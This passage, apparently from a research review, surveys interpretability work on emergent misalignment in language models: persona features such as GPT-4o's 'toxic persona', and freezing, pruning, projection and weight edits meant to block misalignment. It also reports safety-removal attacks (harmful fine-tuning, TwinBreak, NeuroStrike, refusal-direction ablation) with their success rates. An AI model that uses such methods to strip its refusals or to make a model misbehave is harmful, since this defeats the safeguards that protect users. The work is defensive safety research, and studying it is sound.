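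### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known use of model diffing on emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 open-ended prompts.

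They kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning, added each one to the original GPT-4o, and looked for misaligned answers. After adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, they selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character in conversations. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

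Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtracting the direction nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also reports that steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes produced incoherent or truncated answers.

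The autoencoder never saw a fine-tuned model, so this direction, unlike the false belief about ovens, can't have come from fine-tuning. This is good evidence that GPT-4o already had a representation that could produce misalignment. Two other results fit the switch reading. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Bad advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, to a similar degree. That version had no safety training to erode, so the result favors what Drake and Eberstadt call amplification.

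Fine-tuning also weakens some features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the ones that weakened most. The one that fell furthest is normally strongest at the token that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with almost no loss of coherence. Many of the features that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. They seem to protect against the misalignment that the persona features cause.

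In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their comparison is better controlled because they measured each misaligned model against one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity grew weaker. This extends the evidence for a persona mechanism beyond GPT-4o and Qwen.

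Steering with a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. To check that this wasn't a general effect of steering, they also steered with 50 random features per model from the same lists of most-changed features. In the three models they report, random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. Only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. How much a feature had changed did not predict its effect, and the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

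### What a short list leaves out

These lists are short partly because of the methods used. Limiting each token to about 100 active features makes the description of any activation sparse, and researchers then keep only the top three or ten features. Vetter and colleagues found that 7% to 27% of features changed at all, which is more than 9,000 features even at the low end, because the dictionaries had at least 131,000. A small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. Altaf's weight updates had a similar long tail, even after ordinary fine-tuning.

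The choice of dictionary also limits what a comparison can find. OpenAI's autoencoder learned its features from the pretrained model, so it could only describe fine-tuning as a change in the strength of those features. Anything new would have appeared as reconstruction error or as a mixture of existing features. Finding the toxic persona therefore shows that an existing feature took part, but doesn't rule out new ones.

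A feature can also become active in different contexts without changing its direction. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. Both models apparently represented the same concept but used it in different contexts. A method that only counts new directions would miss this change, although the model's behavior could be quite different.

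A feature can also change in strength without a visible change in behavior. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger with only 5% bad data, but misalignment didn't appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could therefore be a useful early warning, but an increase in its strength isn't enough to show that the model is misaligned.

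The reverse case is harder to detect. Suppose a feature has strength f and direction d at a middle layer, and a later layer reads it through a row w, giving

w·(fd) = f(w·d)

If w is perpendicular to d before fine-tuning, the feature has no effect through that row. Fine-tuning can turn w toward d and give the feature a large effect without changing f or d. A comparison of activations at the middle layer would find no change. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids part of this problem by building its dictionary from the change in what the MLPs compute, so it can detect when the MLPs use an old feature in a new way. It could still miss a change in how attention heads use the feature.

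## What happens when the compact part is removed or blocked

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what changed, but not which changes the new behavior depends on. To find out, researchers remove part of the model, or stop fine-tuning from using it, and test the behavior again. On the compact disposition reading, this should end or prevent the behavior. On the compact switch reading, training may create another way to activate the same machinery, and a behavior that disappears may return easily.

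### Freezing the weights that refusal depends on

Wei and colleagues ranked Llama-2-7B-chat's weights by their importance for refusing, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They wanted to test whether this would preserve the model's refusals. If refusal is a disposition held in the top-ranked weights, fine-tuning should have to change them to remove it, so freezing them should protect the model. If those weights are instead a switch for refusal, freezing them should do little, because training can turn refusal off by changing other weights.

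The table gives attack success after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model barely reduced attack success when the attacker fine-tuned on 100 examples. It more than halved attack success when the attacker used 10 examples, but that is a very weak attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism.

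A frozen matrix can also start to behave differently without any of its entries changing. If training in earlier layers shifts its input x by δ, its output becomes

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

DPO made GPT-2's toxic neurons less active by shifting their inputs, while barely changing the neurons themselves. Freezing 67% of a 7-billion-parameter model still leaves more than 2 billion weights trainable, and far smaller updates can change a model's behavior.

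The result fits the switch reading better. A hundred ordinary instructions can't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the model must already have been able to answer them. The protection with 10 examples is harder to interpret. Changing the safety weights may be the fastest way to remove refusal, or a model with fewer trainable weights may learn everything more slowly. Freezing the same number of random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

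Deleting weights before training worked better in Orgad and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment. Deleting weights selected with one kind of bad advice often also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another kind. A frozen weight keeps its value and still affects the model's output, so if fine-tuning only has to activate an existing mechanism, freezing that mechanism's weights leaves it available. Deleting some of those weights can stop the mechanism from working.

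### Blocking directions in the gradient

Removing four persona directions from the residual stream throughout training kept Nadaf's model from becoming misaligned. Nadaf then blocked the same directions in the weights. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part of each layer and one in the MLP, and removed the persona directions from their gradients so that the updates could not write along those directions.

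Filtering the persona directions out of the update barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. The filter should have prevented misalignment if the update caused it by writing those directions itself. The result is more consistent with the update activating mechanisms that other weights can also activate. The model also learned the bad advice nearly as well with the filter, scoring 0.819 on the narrow task compared with 0.902 without it.

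Both of Nadaf's results can hold because a layer can affect the persona directions without writing to them. Let u be a persona direction and e a direction perpendicular to it. The gradient filter stops the update from adding anything along u, but the update can still add 2 units along e. If a later layer already turns each unit of e into half a unit of u, the residual stream still gains 1 unit of u. The filter doesn't remove that unit, but projecting u out of the activations after that layer does, whichever weights produced it.

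If this explanation is right, the persona directions should become active in the gradient-filtered model too, and measuring them there would test this. The comparison between the two methods is also imperfect because the activation experiment trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix instead of two, so Nadaf compares each method only with its own control.

In a third run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time and scored 0.507 on the narrow task. Updating the model directly along these directions can therefore produce some of the misalignment, but training can also produce misalignment without doing so.

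Drake and Eberstadt's measurements also show that very little of an update may point along a persona direction. They examined the matrices that write to the residual stream in five late layers of Qwen2.5-32B. After adapter training on insecure code, the update had 3.2 to 3.7 times as much energy along their persona direction as a random update would, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times after training on secure code. A random update has only 1/5,120 of its energy along any one direction, so even 3.7 times that is about 0.07%. Filtering out this direction would therefore leave nearly all of the update in place.

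Nadaf also blocked the eight weight directions that the updates of three misaligned models share. Fine-tuning does concentrate its changes in these directions. The main measure was the average log-probability of misaligned continuations minus that of aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. Blocking the shared directions lowered this margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 or 0.052 depending on how the questions are grouped. The rate of misaligned answers barely changed, from 22.6% to 20.9%.

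The constraint also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a competent bad author on request. A second margin, which measures this ability, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions left it at 9.56. The shared directions evidently matter for depicting bad characters, but most of the broad misalignment can develop without them.

### Steering away from the persona during training

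Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and tried to push it away from misalignment by subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations throughout training. If the bad advice doesn't depend on the persona, the subtraction should have no more effect than subtracting a random direction. If it does, the result depends on whether training can compensate.

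| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Steering away from the persona direction during training made the models more misaligned, in all three training seeds at both model sizes. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to overcompensation. For example, if giving the bad advice requires a strength of 3 along the persona direction and the experimenters subtract 2, training has to raise the strength to 5. When the subtraction stops after training, the later layers receive the full 5.

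Random directions of the same length had no such effect, so this is good evidence that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice involves the persona. It also shows that a constraint aimed at the right direction can backfire.

Projection doesn't create the same pressure, because it sets the strength along the direction to zero, so changing that strength doesn't affect the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt used projection while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code, then tested the models with it switched off. Across three seeds, 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they projected out a random direction. In the first seed, 8.0% of the coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% in the control, so the model had kept most of the narrow skill. This avoids the main weakness of Nadaf's activation experiment, where the bad advice disappeared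 along with the misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the opposite results to the data. They argue that the persona is only a shortcut for learning insecure code but is part of the solution for learning bad medical advice. However, the two experiments also differ in training method and in whether they used projection or subtraction. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from openly bad advice, which suggests that the choice of operation matters at least as much as the data.

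They also steered toward the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and misalignment stayed at 0.50%, the same as without steering. They conclude that steering during training can't install the behavior. Compensation would lead to the same result, because when steering already supplies the persona direction, training puts less pressure on the model to learn to produce it.

Penalties constrain training less strictly than projection does, and models have learned unwanted behavior despite them. Nadaf cites a study by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu in which misalignment returned in the second pass through the data despite a penalty on the features linked to it. In another study, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, a penalty on movement along a trait's direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's hard projection was still effective after a second pass.

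### Editing the weights after training

A developer who discovers misalignment only after training can try to remove the responsible part from the model's activations, which works partially. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt removed the model's own persona direction while it generated answers. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate about the same. Removing the persona direction in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Removing the persona direction that came from insecure-code training didn't help, so even a causally important direction may be specific to one kind of bad data.

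This kind of removal must be applied every time the model runs. A permanent repair would have to change the weights, and Nadaf tried three weight edits. Under the disposition reading, deleting the right part of the update should remove the misalignment. Under the switch reading, an edit might turn the behavior off but would leave the mechanism behind it intact.

In the first edit, Nadaf tried to separate broad misalignment, a general inclination to misbehave, from the ability to portray a bad author when asked. Nadaf estimated a direction for each, removed from the first direction whatever it shared with the second, and deleted what was left. The ability to portray a bad author fell more than broad misalignment, although the difference was within the margin of error. This is statistically the weakest of the three tests.

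The second edit subtracted the persona component from the updates of three misaligned models. It didn't reduce broad misalignment in any of them, and where it had a detectable effect, it damaged the narrow task more. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so this failure is weak evidence about whether the update as a whole contains a compact disposition.

For the third edit, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the output of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added those directions back to the edited model's activations in increasing amounts. Misalignment began at the same dose as before the edit, 0.15, and rose slightly faster from there. It should have required a larger dose if the edit had removed the disposition. Nadaf also repeated the original search for persona directions in the edited model, and about 97% of what the search found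 lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

These results show that deleting a plausible direction from the weights can have no effect. They don't rule out other weight edits, because all three edits used the same basis. Each deleted directions that matter in the activations from the outputs of the writing matrices. Nadaf found that this basis overlaps the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning updates are concentrated in the eight shared weight directions about a hundred times more strongly than chance would predict, but Nadaf didn't try deleting those directions after training. The conclusions also rest on margins rather than on the edited models' written answers.

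### Whether harmful answers grow back

Pruning can remove a behavior much more thoroughly than Nadaf's edits did, so researchers can test whether the behavior returns. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues took pruned models that could no longer write harmful answers and fine-tuned them on 30 harmful requests with answers. Quick recovery would suggest that the knowledge and most of the machinery survived, because 30 examples should not be enough to rebuild the behavior if pruning had deleted everything it needs.

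According to the automatic harmfulness score, the models largely recovered, but the score overstated how useful their answers were. When asked for a tool that creates fake reviews, the unpruned Llama model described the tool's features in detail and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, yet scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising genocide, the pruned model wrote one condemning it, and the classifier rated that poem as more harmful (0.47) than the unpruned model's poem of praise (0.36).

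Another model rated how much each answer would help a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, and with the opening of a harmful answer supplied, the unpruned models' answers had a median score of 9. The pruned models' answers scored lower, with many more between 1 and 4. Some of these had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content.

Thirty fine-tuning examples can't teach a model about malware, fraud and weapons, so the pruned models must have kept much of that knowledge. This supports the view that the deleted weights acted as a switch, controlling access to abilities that remained intact. But if that were all they did, one might expect a fuller recovery. The deleted weights may also have helped to compose the answers, or 30 examples may have been too few. The recovery also doesn't show which weights were responsible, because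 fine-tuning could have given the deleted weights new values or changed other weights to compensate.

### Telling suppression from removal

A model that no longer misbehaves on ordinary questions may have lost the behavior or may only have stopped showing it. Testing the model in other contexts can help distinguish the two. Drake and Eberstadt used a technique called inoculation, adding a note to the insecure-code training data that presented each request as a legitimate security exercise. With rank-32 adapters, this cut misaligned answers from about 5% to 0 of 800 in each of three seeds. The behavior may still appear in other contexts, however. The educational version of the insecure code relies on a similar framing, and GPT-4.1 trained on it still misbehaved when questions mentioned class materials.

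Nadaf's third edit raised the same concern, because a prompt designed to act as a trigger raised the edited model's preference for misaligned answers above the threshold for counting the behavior as returned. Nadaf tested this at only one dose.

Further training on good data can make misalignment disappear just as easily. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on bad answers from one subject and one type of request, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts. They then fine-tuned it on good answers from each of 12 combinations of subject and request type. Most of these brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever type of request had caused it. The good answers didn't have to match the bad ones in subject or request type, which fits the idea of a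 shared switch. But a low average rate doesn't rule out misalignment returning in certain contexts.

Nadaf proposes the dose test to certify removal, but adding the persona directions also misaligned the original model, before any bad training. A repair that perfectly restored the original model would therefore fail the test if passing requires withstanding a higher dose than the one that misaligns the original. The test detects whether the mechanism for misbehavior is still present, which doesn't show whether the effects of the bad fine-tuning remain.

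One can test for those effects by comparing how quickly the original, misaligned and repaired models learn from the same bad data. Suppose the original takes 60 training steps to reach a 20% rate of misaligned answers. If the repaired model gets there in 10, some of the earlier training has survived. If it also takes 60, the repair has probably undone the fine-tuning, although the mechanisms that make misalignment possible may still be intact. That is enough for a developer who only wants to reverse a bad fine-tuning run, but making a model that can't become misaligned requires much more.

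### Rebuilding refusal in other neurons

Removal can also be used to strengthen safety. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) deleted the neurons that refusal depended on most and retrained the model to refuse without them. If those neurons contained refusal as a compact disposition, the rest of the model would have to learn it from scratch, but a little training should be enough if the rest already had most of what refusing requires.

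Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found the safety neurons with an attack called TwinBreak. It compares activations on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, deletes the 1% of MLP neurons whose activations differ most, and repeats this five times. They then trained the model with DPO on 1,000 safety preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples, deleting more of the identified neurons as training went on. By the end, the model had to refuse without any of them. After training, they restored the deleted neurons, so the finished model had its original safety neurons as well as whatever it had learned to use instead.

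Three attacks tested the retrained models. The first reran TwinBreak from the beginning so that it could search for new safety neurons. The second was NeuroStrike, which uses linear classifiers to find such neurons. The third removed the single activation direction most associated with refusal. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after retraining, where lower is safer.

| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
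|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The retrained models refused only 1% to 4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, about the same as before, although the training data included other prompts from the same test set. Most general ability scores changed by less than 4 points.

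Some of the improvement came from the additional safety training rather than the deletions. In Gemma, DPO without any deletions lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and deleting random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Deleting all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, and deleting them gradually lowered it to 0.23. Gradually deleting the safety neurons therefore accounts for more than half of the drop from 0.71 to 0.23, at least in this model and against this attack.

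It is less certain that safety became less sparse. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say they inferred this from the failed attacks and did not measure how widely safety is distributed. The new safety neurons could be just as sparse but harder for these methods to find. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko partly addressed this by running TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of 5, which deletes about 15% of the neurons it targets. StrongREJECT scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. But StrongREJECT also gives low scores to answers with no useful content, so a model too damaged to write clearly would look safe. A better test would delete increasing numbers of neurons from both versions and track refusals, harmful answers and coherence.

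Retraining on 1,000 preference pairs restored refusal without the original safety neurons, which is consistent with those neurons acting as a switch. But the neurons were deleted gradually, so the model may never have lost refusal completely. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. Their results therefore don't show whether refusal that relies on more neurons would survive fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, which was enough to defeat freezing in Llama-2-7B-chat.
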